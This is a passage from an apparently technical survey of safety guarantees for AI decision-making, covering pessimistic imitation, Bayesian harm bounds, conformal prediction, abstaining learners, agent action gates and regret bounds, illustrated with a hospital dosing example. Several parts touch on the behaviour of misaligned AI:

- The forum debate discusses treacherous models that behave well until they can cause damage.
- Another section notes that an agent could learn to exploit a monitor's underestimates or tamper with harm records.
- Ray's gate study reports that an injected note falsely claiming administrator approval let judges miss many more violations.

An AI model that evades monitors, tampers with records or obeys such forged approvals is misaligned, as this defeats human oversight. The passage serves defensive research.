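s = (number of actions) × (24/w + 12) / c³.

The sum is finite, so the imitator asks less and less often, but it may never stop asking. For example, if θₜ were 1/√t, the sum of the cubes would be finite, but the imitator would still ask about 200 questions in the first 10,000 steps and about 2,000 in the first million.

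Their main theorem is about events, such as a patient's death. Let p be the probability that the event happens within t steps if the demonstrator makes every decision. Let q be the probability that it happens when the imitator is running and the true model stays plausible. At each step, the imitator makes any given action at most 1 + θₜ times as likely as the demonstrator would. Multiplying these factors over all t steps, and using the limit on θₜ, Cohen and colleagues obtain

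q × exp(−(s t²/q)^(1/3)) ≤ p.

If the demonstrator would never cause the event, p is zero and so is q. As p approaches zero, q does too. This result requires that the world respond to an action in the same way regardless of who chose it. For example, a patient must react to 10 mg in the same way whether the software or the pharmacist picked the dose. Unlike earlier theory on imitation, the result does not assume that the world resets after a mistake.

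The inequality is very weak for events that are rare but not impossible. In a favourable case with two actions, a prior of 50% on the true model and a cutoff of 0.1, s is 120,000. Over just ten steps, the theorem then bounds q below 1 only if p is below about one in 10⁹⁹. No pharmacist is that reliable, so for realistic demonstrators the theorem shows little more than that the imitator won't do what the demonstrator would never do.

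The learner itself did much better in a toy simulation. Cohen and colleagues simulated a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients, each of whom quits if the recommendations clearly stop matching their tastes. The learner, which imitated the agent, considered about half a million models of the agent. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked an average of about 487 questions per run, and no client ever quit. The theorem's limit s for this case, assuming equal priors, is about 2 × 10⁵⁰.

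Pessimistic imitation of this kind can also restrain a system that pursues a reward. One common method penalises the system for departing from an imitation of a trusted person. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) argues that the imitator should be pessimistic and allowed to ask for help. An ordinary Bayesian imitator rules out only actions that its evidence shows the person would never take, whereas a pessimistic one also rules out actions the person *might* never take.

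### How many questions are enough?

Michael Cohen presented the imitator in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (michaelcohen, 2021), a post on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers. The title refers to the worry that training may select a model with its own goals, which predicts well until it has a chance to do damage. Commenters called such models *treacherous*. To guard against them, the imitator asks a question whenever plausible models disagree, and much of the debate concerned how many questions it would need to ask.

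Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, described a case with N decisions and N models of a demonstrator, only one of which is correct. At one unknown decision, all the wrong models predict the same catastrophic action, and only the correct model predicts a different one. At each of the other decisions, a single wrong model differs from the rest, which predict the right action. The learner can't tell which decision is the dangerous one, because one model always disagrees with all the others, so it has to ask the demonstrator every time. If each model has a prior of 1/N, the number of questions grows as 1/w, where w is the correct model's prior. Christiano guessed that w could be below 2 to the power of −10¹⁴, which would require far too many questions to be practical.

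This can happen without treachery. The hospital could have thousands of models of its pharmacist, each wrong about only one rare combination of drugs, and it might have to ask about every combination.

Cohen accepted the conclusion but noted that earlier answers would have eliminated some models. Cohen added that "the bound I prove is worse", because c must be smaller than w, so the 1/c³ and 1/w in s together grow at least as fast as 1/w⁴. But Cohen called the hard case "pretty preposterous" as a model of the real world. At first, each observation should eliminate a large share of the wrong models, so the number of questions would grow only with the logarithm of 1/w. Later, the number would depend on how much weight treacherous models have relative to the correct one. Cohen expected many of them to act treacherously at the same opportune moments, so a single question could eliminate many.

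Alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy proposed an algorithm that needs fewer questions. It assumes two possible actions, a demonstrator who never acts at random, and a known limit m on the total prior weight of treacherous models. For each action, the algorithm adds up the prior weights of the surviving models that favour it. If one action leads by more than m, the algorithm takes it, because that action would still lead without the treacherous models. It also acts if all surviving models agree. Otherwise it asks the demonstrator what to do.

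While the surviving models have much more total weight than m, each question eliminates about half of that weight, because the two sides are nearly equal. Reducing the weight to about m therefore takes roughly log(1/m) questions. After that, each question eliminates at least one model. The algorithm has already discarded every model with a prior below w, so at most about m/w can remain. If w is one in a million and m is one in a thousand, the total is on the order of 1,000 questions, compared with about a million in Christiano's case.

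Cohen called this "very nice and short" but was less sure that it would extend to demonstrators who act at random, because probabilities that shrink to zero can still add up to infinity. Christiano agreed that it resolved the question for predictable demonstrators, and expected something like the square of m/w for random ones. The size of m/w was still an open question. In *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Christiano suggested that if a full model takes a trillion bits to describe, the correct one could easily need 100 bits more than a treacherous one. Under a prior that halves with every extra bit, m/w would then be about 2¹⁰⁰.

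Cohen's best guess was that the correct model is shorter than a treacherous one, since a treacherous model has to compute both the right answer and when to betray. Christiano replied that part of a program can be longer than the whole, because a short program can generate a long one and run it. Neither had a way to measure m/w, the ratio that mainly determines the number of questions.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes a more recent agent that depends much less on the prior. Actual rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent thinks a large negative reward is possible. Once it is used to good rewards, it therefore has little to gain and a lot to lose from trying anything new. It hands control to a trusted mentor whenever it expects to do badly, and also at random moments that become less frequent over time.

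Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor at almost every step, and their limit on its shortfall grows with ln(1/w) instead of 1/w. For a prior w of one in a million, ln(1/w) is about 14, while 1/w is a million. They also prove that the agent never causes a sufficiently simple kind of event unless a mentor has caused it first. An event is simple if a short computer program could recognise it, so the guarantee may not cover a disaster that only a long program could recognise.

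### Truth, computation and records

All these results assume that the true theory, or the true model of the demonstrator, has a prior probability above zero. Suppose a coin is fair, but the only theories are that it lands heads 60% of the time and that it lands heads 40% of the time. Bengio and colleagues show that in cases like this, the posterior never settles, because each theory's probability comes close to 1 infinitely often and then collapses. With independent data, the posterior does concentrate on the theories closest to the truth, but even those could still be badly wrong about harm. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption is unrealistic in many settings, since a computer model of a person will never match the person exactly.

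Even if the true theory is on the list, someone has to choose the cutoff, which requires a lower limit on the true theory's prior. The hospital could read this limit off its list of three theories. For a realistic system with a huge number of theories, Cohen and colleagues say they have no general advice on how to estimate the limit.

The bound can also remain too cautious indefinitely. If two theories make the same predictions about everything the hospital observes but different predictions about the higher dose, their relative weights never change, and the more pessimistic one may block the dose forever. Bengio and colleagues list this among their open problems and suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour might help.

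The bound is also hard to compute. A computer can update every weight exactly for 1,024 theories, but not for all the theories that might describe a hospital. Finding the most pessimistic plausible theory is even harder than estimating the posterior. Bengio and colleagues suggest training neural networks to approximate both, but the networks' errors could make the bound too low. An agent that proposes actions might even learn to find those whose risk the network underestimates.

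*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) tested simpler guardrails on agents built on language models. These guardrails use a model to predict what each action will lead to. Giving the predictions more influence did not steadily improve safety. Using them to restrict the agent's actions could improve safety, but how much depended on the model and the environment. The restrictions could also reduce the number of tasks the agent completed, and they required much more computation. These guardrails don't compute the Bayesian bound, so the results don't contradict the theorem, but they suggest that good predictions of harm are hard to get.

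Finally, the data have to record harm correctly. Suppose one theory predicts when patients come to harm and another predicts when the hospital *records* that they did. Both fit the data equally well until the first recording error. After that, the theory about records fits better, so the system may come to treat unrecorded harm as no harm. Bengio and colleagues have a partial answer. With a low enough cutoff, both theories very probably stay plausible until the first error. If the theory about real harm also counts tampering with the records as harmful, the guardrail can block the first attempt to tamper. But it can't block errors with other causes, such as a nurse forgetting to report a bad reaction.

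### A guarantee about the training process

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) tries to address the problem of computing the Bayesian posterior by training a neural network, the Predictor, to approximate it. The Predictor would then serve as a guardrail. Training never rewards the Predictor for what happens after people use its answers, so it should not learn to steer events. But training might still produce a Predictor that underestimates harm in the very cases where that leads to disaster.

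The guardrail compares the predicted risk of releasing an answer with the predicted risk of withholding it. It withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the *log-odds* of harm, the logarithm of p/(1 − p) where p is the predicted risk, by at least a set threshold. Going from a 1% risk to a 2% risk adds about 0.70, and going from one in a million to two in a million adds about 0.69. For small risks, the threshold therefore limits roughly how many times larger the risk may become.

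A *dangerous* Predictor is one that, even with the guardrail in place, raises the log-odds of a specified disaster over its whole period of use by more than an acceptable amount. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues sort all possible Predictors into bands with about the same training loss. Their theorem states that, at every step of training,

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band when the networks start out random, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share within a band. After training, the dangerous share in every band is therefore at most C × R, and so is the average over all bands. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability of a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

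The theorem's usefulness therefore depends on arguments that C and R are small, since nobody can compute either directly. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues argue that R is tiny because a disaster would require many coordinated errors. In their example, a chatbot gradually damages the mental health of 100 users, which requires the guardrail to miss 100 dangerous replies to each user. If 1% of Predictors made any given error and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They present this number only as an illustration, and it is probably far too optimistic. A network that misjudges one kind of manipulative reply is likely to misjudge thousands of similar ones, so a single flaw could cause most of the errors.

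The paper also describes how to test its claim that R is small, by training many Predictors and searching each band for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute the claim, but finding none would not confirm it.

The probability in the 2026 theorem is over the randomness of training, whereas the 2024 bound limits the true risk of each action. The 2026 theorem also measures danger by the ideal posterior, not the true state of the world, so a Predictor could satisfy it and still approve a harmful action if the data contain no evidence of the hazard. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues exclude such mistakes from their claim.

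Bengio, Richardson and colleagues also warn that small increases in risk can accumulate over many answers. If each answer could add 0.01 to the log-odds of a disaster and these increases added up, 1,000 answers could add 10, raising a one-in-a-million risk to about 2%. They leave it to whoever builds such a system to establish how the increases combine.

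## Conformal prediction and abstention: errors per case and errors on average

The harm bounds of Bengio and colleagues assume that the true theory of the world is among those the system considers. *Conformal prediction*, which Vladimir Vovk and others introduced in 1999, does not require this assumption. It puts an interval around a model's prediction, and the interval contains the true value with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The model can be a neural network or a crude rule of thumb, because a bad model only makes the intervals wider. But the 95% is an average over cases, and the probability for a particular case can be much lower.

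### How the interval gets its width

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, describe a simple version called *split conformal prediction*. The hospital could use it as follows:

1. Take past patients with a known best dose and divide them into two groups.
2. Use one group to fit a model that predicts the best dose.
3. Predict the best dose for everyone in the other group, the *calibration set*, and write down how far off each prediction was.
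4. Sort these errors. With 99 calibration patients and a 95% target, the margin is the 95th smallest error, say 4 mg.
5. Give each new patient an interval from 4 mg below the predicted dose to 4 mg above it.

With n calibration patients and a permitted error rate of α, the margin is the kth smallest error, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up.

The proof relies on the rank of the new patient's error once it is added to the 99 others. If the patients are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, the new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It therefore has a 95% chance of being among the 95 smallest, in which case it is no larger than the margin. Independent draws from a fixed distribution are always exchangeable.

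A margin of 4 mg is less than the 5 mg the hospital allows, so the predicted dose is safe whenever the interval contains the best dose. To match its 0.1% per-instance bound, the hospital would need at least 999 calibration patients. With exactly 999, the margin would be the largest error among them. With fewer, the rank given by the formula would exceed the number of errors, so the margin would be infinite.

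### What the 95% is a probability over

The 95% is an average over both the calibration patients and the next patient. An unlucky calibration set could therefore produce a margin that is too narrow for everyone who comes later, which is the problem that Bian and Barber describe. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, shows that for split conformal prediction the problem is limited. With probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration set, the chance of a miss for the next patient is at most

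α + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

For α = 5% and δ = 5%, this bound is 8.9% with 1,000 calibration patients and 6.2% with 10,000. A hospital that wants an error rate of at most 5% with its own calibration set, and not just on average over possible sets, can aim for a lower rate. With 10,000 patients, that rate would be 3.8%.

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* describes a version of conformal prediction that uses all past data without splitting them and adds each patient to the data before the next one arrives. If the patients are exchangeable, misses at different steps are independent, so they do not tend to cluster. Over 10,000 patients, a 5% error rate would then produce about 500 misses, usually between about 455 and 545.

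The average over patients is harder to remove. Suppose a tenth of the hospital's patients have weak kidneys, which makes their best dose hard to predict, but every patient gets the same 4 mg margin.

| Patients | Number | Intervals that contain the best dose | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal kidneys | 9,000 | 99% | 90 |
| Weak kidneys | 1,000 | 59% | 410 |
| All | 10,000 | 95% | 500 |

The 95% guarantee holds even though 82% of the misses fall on a tenth of the patients. For prediction intervals, statisticians call this kind of guarantee *marginal coverage*, and they call a guarantee of 95% for every individual patient *conditional coverage*.

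Even an optimal procedure can have this problem. Lei and Wasserman (2012), in *Distribution Free Prediction Bands*, consider two independent quantities, x and y, that both follow a standard bell curve. The smallest region that contains 90% of the pairs is a disc around the origin. Predictions of y from x using this disc are right 97% of the time when x is 0, but only 56% of the time when x is 2. When x is beyond about 2.15 in either direction, which happens in 3% of cases, the disc contains no value of y. Since x carries no information about y, the sensible prediction would be the same interval every time.

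### Why no method can cover every case

Vovk proves, as do Lei and Wasserman, that no method can usefully guarantee conditional coverage without assumptions about the distribution. If features such as weight and blood values vary continuously, no past patient exactly matches the new one. Patients very similar to the new one might respond to the drug quite differently from everyone else, and the hospital's records would almost certainly not show it. An interval with a guarantee for every possible distribution has to allow for such a difference, however large. In Vovk's version of the theorem, a method with this guarantee must give almost every patient an infinitely long interval with probability at least 1 − α.

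A similar result holds if the hospital chooses from a fixed list of doses. Each dose on the list must appear in the prediction with probability at least 1 − α, whether or not it is plausible for that patient. With 20 doses and a 95% target, the prediction would contain at least 19 of them on average. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) reports that researchers have proved similar limits for estimating an average or a median, such as the average best dose for patients exactly like this one.

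Barber and colleagues consider a weaker requirement, 95% coverage for every group that makes up at least 10% of patients, however anyone defines the group. Intervals that are right 99.5% of the time overall meet this requirement, because even if all the misses fell within one such group, they would affect at most 0.5% / 10% = 5% of it. If prediction errors follow a bell curve, these intervals are 43% wider than ordinary 95% intervals, and the difference is larger when extreme errors are more common. Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do substantially better.

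The hospital can also get 95% coverage within particular groups if it names them in advance. For example, it can calibrate predictions for patients with weak kidneys using only the errors for earlier patients with weak kidneys. Each group needs at least 19 calibration patients of its own for a 95% target and at least 999 for 99.9%. For overlapping groups, Barber and colleagues give each patient the widest margin required by any group the patient belongs to. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) describes another partial way around the impossibility result, which is to require the right coverage only on average under a chosen weighting of the cases.

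All of these methods still guarantee only an average error rate within each group. Some patients with weak kidneys will be harder to dose than others, and we can't tell which from the group's guarantee.

### Adjusting the intervals as conditions change

Exchangeability fails if patients change over time, for example during a flu season. Statisticians can reweight the calibration data if they know how the population has changed, but often nobody knows. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, instead adjust the width of the intervals after every prediction. Their method aims for a long-run error rate of α but uses a working rate αₜ to build the interval at step t. It then updates the working rate:

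αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ),

where errₜ is 1 if the interval missed and 0 if it didn't, and γ is the step size. A miss lowers the working rate, which widens the next interval. A hit raises it slightly, which narrows the next interval. With a 5% target and Gibbs and Candès' step size of 0.005, a miss lowers the rate by 0.00475 and a hit raises it by 0.00025, so 19 hits cancel out one miss.

If the working rate falls below 0, the interval becomes infinite and can't miss, so the rate goes back up. If it rises above 1, the interval is empty and has to miss, so the rate comes back down. The rate therefore always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Since its total change over T steps is γ(αT − number of misses), the number of misses can't stray far from αT. Dividing by T gives the theorem:

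|misses/T − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT).

This guarantee holds for any sequence of cases, even one that an adversary chooses. For the hospital, if the working rate starts at 5%, the number of misses is always within 191 of the target number. After 10,000 patients, the miss rate is between 3.1% and 6.9%. After only 100 patients, the bound is too loose to rule out any miss rate.

Gibbs and Candès tested the method on stock prices, aiming to predict each day's volatility correctly 90% of the time. During the 2008 financial crisis, ordinary conformal intervals failed for the mortgage company Fannie Mae, while the adaptive ones were correct close to 90% of the time when averaged over two-year periods. The adaptive method also performed well on the other 11 stocks.

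But the theorem permits long runs of misses. If the hospital's first 3,800 intervals all contained the best dose, the working rate would climb from 5% to 100%. The next 211 intervals could all miss before the working rate fell below zero. The miss rate over the whole run would be 5.3%, well within the theorem's limit. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes the guarantee as weaker than the usual one because it holds only on average over the stream of data.

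### An empty answer every twentieth time

A procedure can even meet the target without looking at any data. For 19 patients in a row, it gives an interval containing every possible dose, and for the twentieth it gives an empty interval. Only the empty interval misses the best dose, so the miss rate is exactly 5% after every 20 patients. *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (2023) uses a procedure of this kind to show that coverage alone is too weak a standard, and *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) includes one as a baseline called "Trivial Predictor".

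A doctor who sees "95%" beside an interval will probably take it as the chance that the interval is right for this patient. Here, 95% is only the share of intervals that are right across the sequence. The chance for an individual patient is 100% for 19 patients and zero for the twentieth.

A small change to the trick satisfies even the conditional guarantee. As Barber and colleagues note, a procedure can randomly give each patient either an interval containing every dose, with probability 95%, or an empty one. Every patient then has a 95% chance of a correct answer, whatever their age or kidney function, but no patient learns anything. Coverage for each case therefore doesn't make the intervals useful, and showing that they are reasonably narrow takes a separate argument.

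One way to rule out these tricks is to require low regret as well. *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* finds that the regret of the data-free procedure grows in proportion to T under a loss that penalises intervals for being too wide or too narrow. But low regret can't replace the coverage guarantee. *The Relationship between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction* (2025) reports that low regret implies marginal coverage when the data are independent draws from a fixed distribution, but not when an adversary chooses them.

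### Errors among the cases a procedure answers

When the software outputs "any dose could be the best one", it is in practice abstaining, because the pharmacist still has to set the dose. If the software sends 19 patients to the pharmacist and gives the twentieth an unsafe dose, it makes an error in 5% of all cases but in 100% of the cases it answers.

Less extreme procedures have the same gap. Suppose the software sets doses for 2,000 of the 10,000 patients, sends the rest to the pharmacist, and makes 100 errors. The errors affect 1% of all patients but 5% of those whose doses the software set. In general, if errors affect at most a share α of all cases and the procedure answers a share s, the error rate among answered cases can be as high as α/s. The hospital's per-instance bound of 0.1% counts an abstention as safe, so if the software set doses for only one patient in 100, chosen at random,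 the bound would allow 10% of those doses to be unsafe.

A hospital that wants to know how many patients the software will harm needs the error rate over all cases. A patient whose dose came from the software has more reason to ask about the error rate among answered cases. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) uses a third measure, the share of all cases in which the procedure both answered and was right. In the example, this is 1,900 out of 10,000, or 19%. A procedure can't raise this share by abstaining, because the cases it abstains on still count in the total. The paper also studies a problem the hospital might face, in which the procedure learns the correct answer only when it abstains.

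### Learners that know what they know

In *Knows What It Knows*, Li, Littman and Walsh (2008) set a much stricter standard for answered cases. At each step, an adversary picks a case, and the learner either predicts the answer or says "I don't know". Each prediction's error must be at most ε. A single larger error makes the whole run a failure, and the probability of a failed run must be at most δ. The learner can't meet this whole-run bound by always abstaining, because the number of times it may say "I don't know" is also limited. It sees the correct answer, or a noisy version of it, only when it abstains.

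In the simplest general method, the learner keeps a list of all the rules that might be true. If every rule gives the same answer, the learner gives that answer. If they disagree, it abstains, sees the correct answer and crosses off every rule that was wrong. Each abstention eliminates at least one rule, so with N rules and no noise the learner abstains at most N − 1 times. For the same reason, in the hard case that Christiano raised against Cohen's imitator, the learner needs about as many questions as there are models.

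Li and colleagues illustrate the method with a bar where one regular customer starts fights and another prevents them. The learner predicts whether a given group will fight. With 10 regulars, there are 1,024 possible groups, and a learner that only memorised outcomes might have to abstain on every one. But there are only 90 ways to choose the troublemaker and the peacemaker, so the list method abstains at most 89 times.

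Noise makes learning slower. To learn the probability of a side effect to within 5 percentage points, with a 1% chance of failure, the method has to abstain about 1,060 times.

The ban on errors can force a learner to abstain very often. Suppose a drug is safe only if a patient has every feature on an unknown list, drawn from 40 yes-or-no features. A learner that may make errors can guess "unsafe" whenever it is unsure and will be wrong at most 41 times. A learner that may not make errors could have to abstain on the order of 2²⁰ times, or about a million. The hospital would accept withholding a safe drug from 41 patients, but not giving an unsafe drug to 41 patients, and the ban on errors rules out both equally. *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (2010) studies learners that may make a few errors in exchange for fewer abstentions.

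The guarantee also depends on the true rule being on the list. If it isn't, the limit on abstentions still holds, but the remaining rules may all yield the same wrong dose, which the learner will then give without asking anyone. *Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) drops this assumption and limits regret instead, with a fixed penalty for each abstention.

### Certificates for AI agents

Similar methods now apply to AI agents that send emails, move money or edit files. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) studies gates that check each action before the agent carries it out. A language model, the *judge*, scores how likely the action is to violate a policy, and the gate blocks the action if the score is above a threshold.

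Ray sets the threshold with a method related to split conformal prediction, using only examples of violations. This limits the probability that the gate allows an action, given that the action is a violation. If an episode has H steps and each step has a limit of δ/H, the union bound limits the chance of any violation in the episode to δ. For 20 steps and a 5% limit, the gate may miss at most 0.25% of violations at each step, which takes at least 399 example violations to certify. Ray also gives a version that avoids dividing by H by calibrating on whole episodes, but it needs past episodes that are exchangeable with future ones.

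Ray tested 23 judges on 132 short instructions from AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents. Of these, 97 were ordinary user tasks and 35 were the goals of attackers who hide instructions in the data an agent reads. Ray repeatedly split the items in half, calibrated on one half and tested on the other. With a limit of 5% for a single step, every judge's gate had to block everything, probably because a 5% limit needs at least 19 example violations and half of 35 is at most 18. With a 10% limit, a gate using the model Gemma-2-9B missed 1% of violations but blocked 78% of the harmless tasks.

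The certificate assumes that violations during use are exchangeable with the violations used for calibration. An attacker can break this assumption by changing the text that the judge reads. Ray added a short note saying an administrator had already approved the action. At a fixed threshold, this raised the share of missed violations by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of the 11 judges tested. If an attack can raise the miss probability by at most η at each step, the limit for the episode becomes δ + Hη. Over 20 steps, a one-point increase per step adds 20 points to the limit. Stricter calibration can compensate only if someone has verified that η is below δ/H.

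The gate can also change which actions the agent proposes. Ray ran an agent through 949 episodes without a gate and then with each of two gates.

| | No gate | Strict gate | Light gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls blocked | None | 78% | 12% |
| Successful attacks | 45 | 4 | 30 |
| Tasks completed | 25.4% | 18.0% | 24.3% |

The strict gate prevented most attacks but also considerably reduced the number of completed tasks. The light gate's effect was not statistically significant. In a separate comparison of 389 matched episodes, the strict gate stopped 34 attacks that succeeded without it, but 5 attacks succeeded only with it. For the light gate, the numbers were 29 and 22. Ray concludes that blocking an action changes what the agent does next, so data from an agent without a gate may not show how safe it will be with one.

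### A fresh sample for the power grid

Power grid operators have to make sure that the failure of any single line won't overload the others. Fully simulating every failure takes too long to repeat after each control decision, so operators use a quick estimate to decide which failures they can skip. *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (Manoharan, 2026) uses simulations of three public test grids to test ways of keeping the share of skipped failures that would cause an overload below 15%.

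A fixed threshold, calibrated on past data, worked on one grid. On the other two, when demand rose, 50% to 86% of the skipped failures would have caused an overload. Manoharan then adjusted the threshold with the method of Gibbs and Candès, which helped, but on the largest grid the share stayed at about 50%. Under stress, the quick estimate predicted no overload for 97% of a set of failures that all caused one, so no threshold could separate them from the safe ones.

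Manoharan's result doesn't contradict Gibbs and Candès' theorem, which counts errors among all cases. When the working error rate falls below zero, their procedure gives an infinite interval, which counts as correct. Manoharan counts errors only among the failures that the operator skips. Simulating more failures in full reduces the number of errors, but it doesn't lower the error rate among those still skipped.

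At each control decision, Manoharan runs full simulations on a fresh random sample of the possible failures. The method then tests possible thresholds, starting with the strictest, and stops when the sample can no longer show with 90% confidence that overloads make up at most 15% of the failures below the threshold. Every failure above the chosen threshold gets a full simulation. The only randomness in the guarantee comes from the choice of sample, so it holds however much the grid has changed and however bad the quick estimate is, though a bad estimate leads to more simulations.

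The table compares three methods on the largest grid after a change in operating conditions.

| Method | Overloads among skipped failures | Failures simulated in full |
|---|---|---|
| Trust the quick estimate | 33.5% | 1% |
| Threshold from past data | 67.1% | Almost none |
| Fresh sample | 1.1% | 47% |

Across the three grids, the fresh sample saved between 29% and 75% of the full simulations at each decision. Manoharan also checked the 90% confidence level over thousands of larger batches of failures. The guarantee allows the share of overloads to exceed 15% in up to 10% of batches. It did so in 5.8% of batches on one grid and in none on the other two.

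The 15% limit includes the sampled failures, which the operator has already checked. If the sample contains a fifth of the failures below the threshold, all the overloads could be in the other four fifths, so the limit for the unchecked failures is 15% / 0.8, or 18.75%. This limit applies to them only as a group. One of them could be certain to overload the grid, and if it is the failure of a major line, a low rate among the others does little to limit the damage. Manoharan therefore suggests that operators always run a full simulation for the few failures that would do the most damage.

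## Regret bounds and what they leave open

Many regret bounds hold however conditions change, as Manoharan's guarantee does, but without requiring a fresh random sample at each decision. In exchange, they limit only the total loss relative to a comparator.

Let ℓₜ(a) be the loss from taking action a in case t. If the procedure takes action aₜ and the comparator would have taken cₜ, then

regret = sum of ℓₜ(aₜ) − sum of ℓₜ(cₜ),

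where both sums run over all T cases. If there are several comparators, the second sum is the total loss of the best one, which nobody can identify until the sequence is over.

Suppose the hospital has 100 candidate dosing rules, including its old chart, and software that picks one of them for each patient. An unsafe dose counts as a loss of 1 and a safe dose as a loss of 0, so that regret can be compared with the per-instance bound. If the software gives 130 unsafe doses and the best single rule would have given 40 to the same patients, the software's regret is the difference, 90. Regret can be negative, because software that switches between rules can do better than any single rule.

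A regret bound can limit either the expected regret or, with high probability, the regret of a single run. *Bias no more* (2020) notes that Exp3, a classic algorithm for bandit problems, has nearly optimal expected regret, but with constant probability its regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, T. Both can be true because runs with negative regret can offset runs with large positive regret in the average. For example, if one run in 20 had a regret of 1,900 and the other 19 each had a regret of −100, the average would be zero.

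### The Hedge algorithm

Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire introduced an algorithm called Hedge in the 1990s. The hospital could use it as follows:

1. Give every rule a weight of 1.
2. For each patient, pick a rule at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and give the dose it recommends.
3. Once the patient's best dose is known, work out the loss of every rule, including those that Hedge didn't pick.
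4. Multiply each rule's weight by e^(−η × loss) and go on to the next patient.

The number η (eta) determines how quickly Hedge adjusts the rules' weights. For 100 rules and 10,000 patients, the best choice is about 0.061, so each unsafe recommendation reduces a rule's weight by about 6%. A rule with 50 more unsafe recommendations than another has about a twentieth of the other's weight.

For N rules and losses between 0 and 1, Hedge's expected regret against the best rule is at most

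√((T/2) ln N).

For the hospital, this is √(5,000 × 4.605), or about 152 unsafe doses more than the best rule.

The proof tracks the total weight of all the rules, which starts at N. If Hedge's expected loss on a patient is h, a standard inequality called Hoeffding's lemma shows that the new total is at most e^(−ηh + η²/8) times the old one. Let H be Hedge's expected loss over the whole run. After T patients, the total weight is at most N × e^(−ηH + η²T/8). But it is also at least the weight of the best rule alone, which is e^(−ηB) if that rule's total loss is B. Combining the two limits, taking logarithms and dividing by η gives

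H − B ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

A small η makes the first term large because Hedge is slow to shift weight away from bad rules, while a large η makes the second term large because Hedge shifts weight too much in response to chance. Setting η = √(8 ln N / T) minimizes their sum and makes the two terms equal, at about 76 each for the hospital.

The proof doesn't depend on where the patients come from. They can change with the seasons, or an adversary who knows all the weights can choose them, as long as the adversary can't predict Hedge's next random pick. The guarantee would fail without that randomness. Suppose there are two rules and exactly one of them is safe for each patient. If the software picked its rule predictably, an adversary could always send a patient for whom that rule was unsafe. The software would fail on all 10,000 patients, while the better rule would fail on at most 5,000.

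Having a hundred times as many patients raises the total limit only tenfold, so the limit per dose falls from 1.5% to 0.15%. Going from 100 candidate rules to 10,000 raises the total limit only from 152 to 215.

No algorithm can do much better against every sequence. If a coin toss decided whether each rule was safe for each patient, any procedure would give 5,000 unsafe doses on average. The best of 100 rules would give about 125 fewer by chance, so the procedure's expected regret would be about 125.

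For a high-probability bound, the hospital has to add √((T/2) ln(1/δ)) to the limit. With δ = 5%, this adds 122, for a total of 274. The regret bound the hospital received allows 5,000 mg more loss than its old chart, with no single loss above 20 mg. Scaling each loss to between 0 and 1 means dividing by 20, which gives a limit of 250. Hedge can meet this limit with up to 25 candidate rules, including the chart, but not with 100.

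Hedge also requires the result that every rule would have produced. If the hospital works out the best dose for only a random 1% of its patients, it can run the updates on those 100 patients alone. The limit for them is about 15, or about 1,517 when scaled to all 10,000. The doctor in Foster and Rakhlin's example sees only the result of the treatment given, so an algorithm such as Exp3 has to estimate the results of the others. A standard limit on its expected regret is 2√(NT ln N), or about 4,292 extra failures in 10,000 doses.

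### What 152 extra failures can look like

Failures can be concentrated in one group without exceeding the regret bound. Software that gave an unsafe dose to all 100 infants and nobody else would have a regret of at most 100, well within the limit. The hospital could run a separate copy of Hedge for infants, which would lower the limit for them to about 15, but the hospital would have to name the group in advance, as with conformal prediction.

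The bound also doesn't determine when the failures happen. Suppose there are only two rules. Rule A is safe for the first 5,000 patients but unsafe for the last 5,000, perhaps because a new supplier's drug is stronger. Rule B is the reverse. Hedge soon chooses A almost every time. After the change, A's total loss rises but doesn't catch up with B's until the last patient, so Hedge mostly keeps choosing A and gives about 4,970 of the last 5,000 patients an unsafe dose. Its expected regret is still close to zero, because either rule alone would also have failed 5,000 times.

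Low regret is reassuring only to the extent that the comparator is safe. A stricter form of regret compares the procedure with the best *sequence* of rules that switches a few times. This helps when rule A never fails in the first half of the cases and rule B never fails in the second half. Switching from A to B halfway through would then avoid every failure, so a procedure with low regret against that sequence would have to switch soon after the halfway point. But if no candidate rule is safe for some type of patient, switching between rules can't protect those patients.

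The formula also compares the two policies only on the patients who actually came. If a patient gets too low a dose and returns sicker a week later, the comparator's loss is measured on the sicker patient, even if the comparator would have cured the patient the first time. This comparison can therefore make a procedure that causes irreparable harm look as good as any other.

### Comparing the two totals

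Suppose one of the hospital's 100 rules never gives an unsafe dose. Hedge's regret is then the number of unsafe doses it gives, so we can compare the limit on its regret directly with a per-instance limit of 0.001.

| Decisions | Expected failures allowed by a limit of 0.001 | Expected failures allowed by Hedge's bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 152 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 480 |
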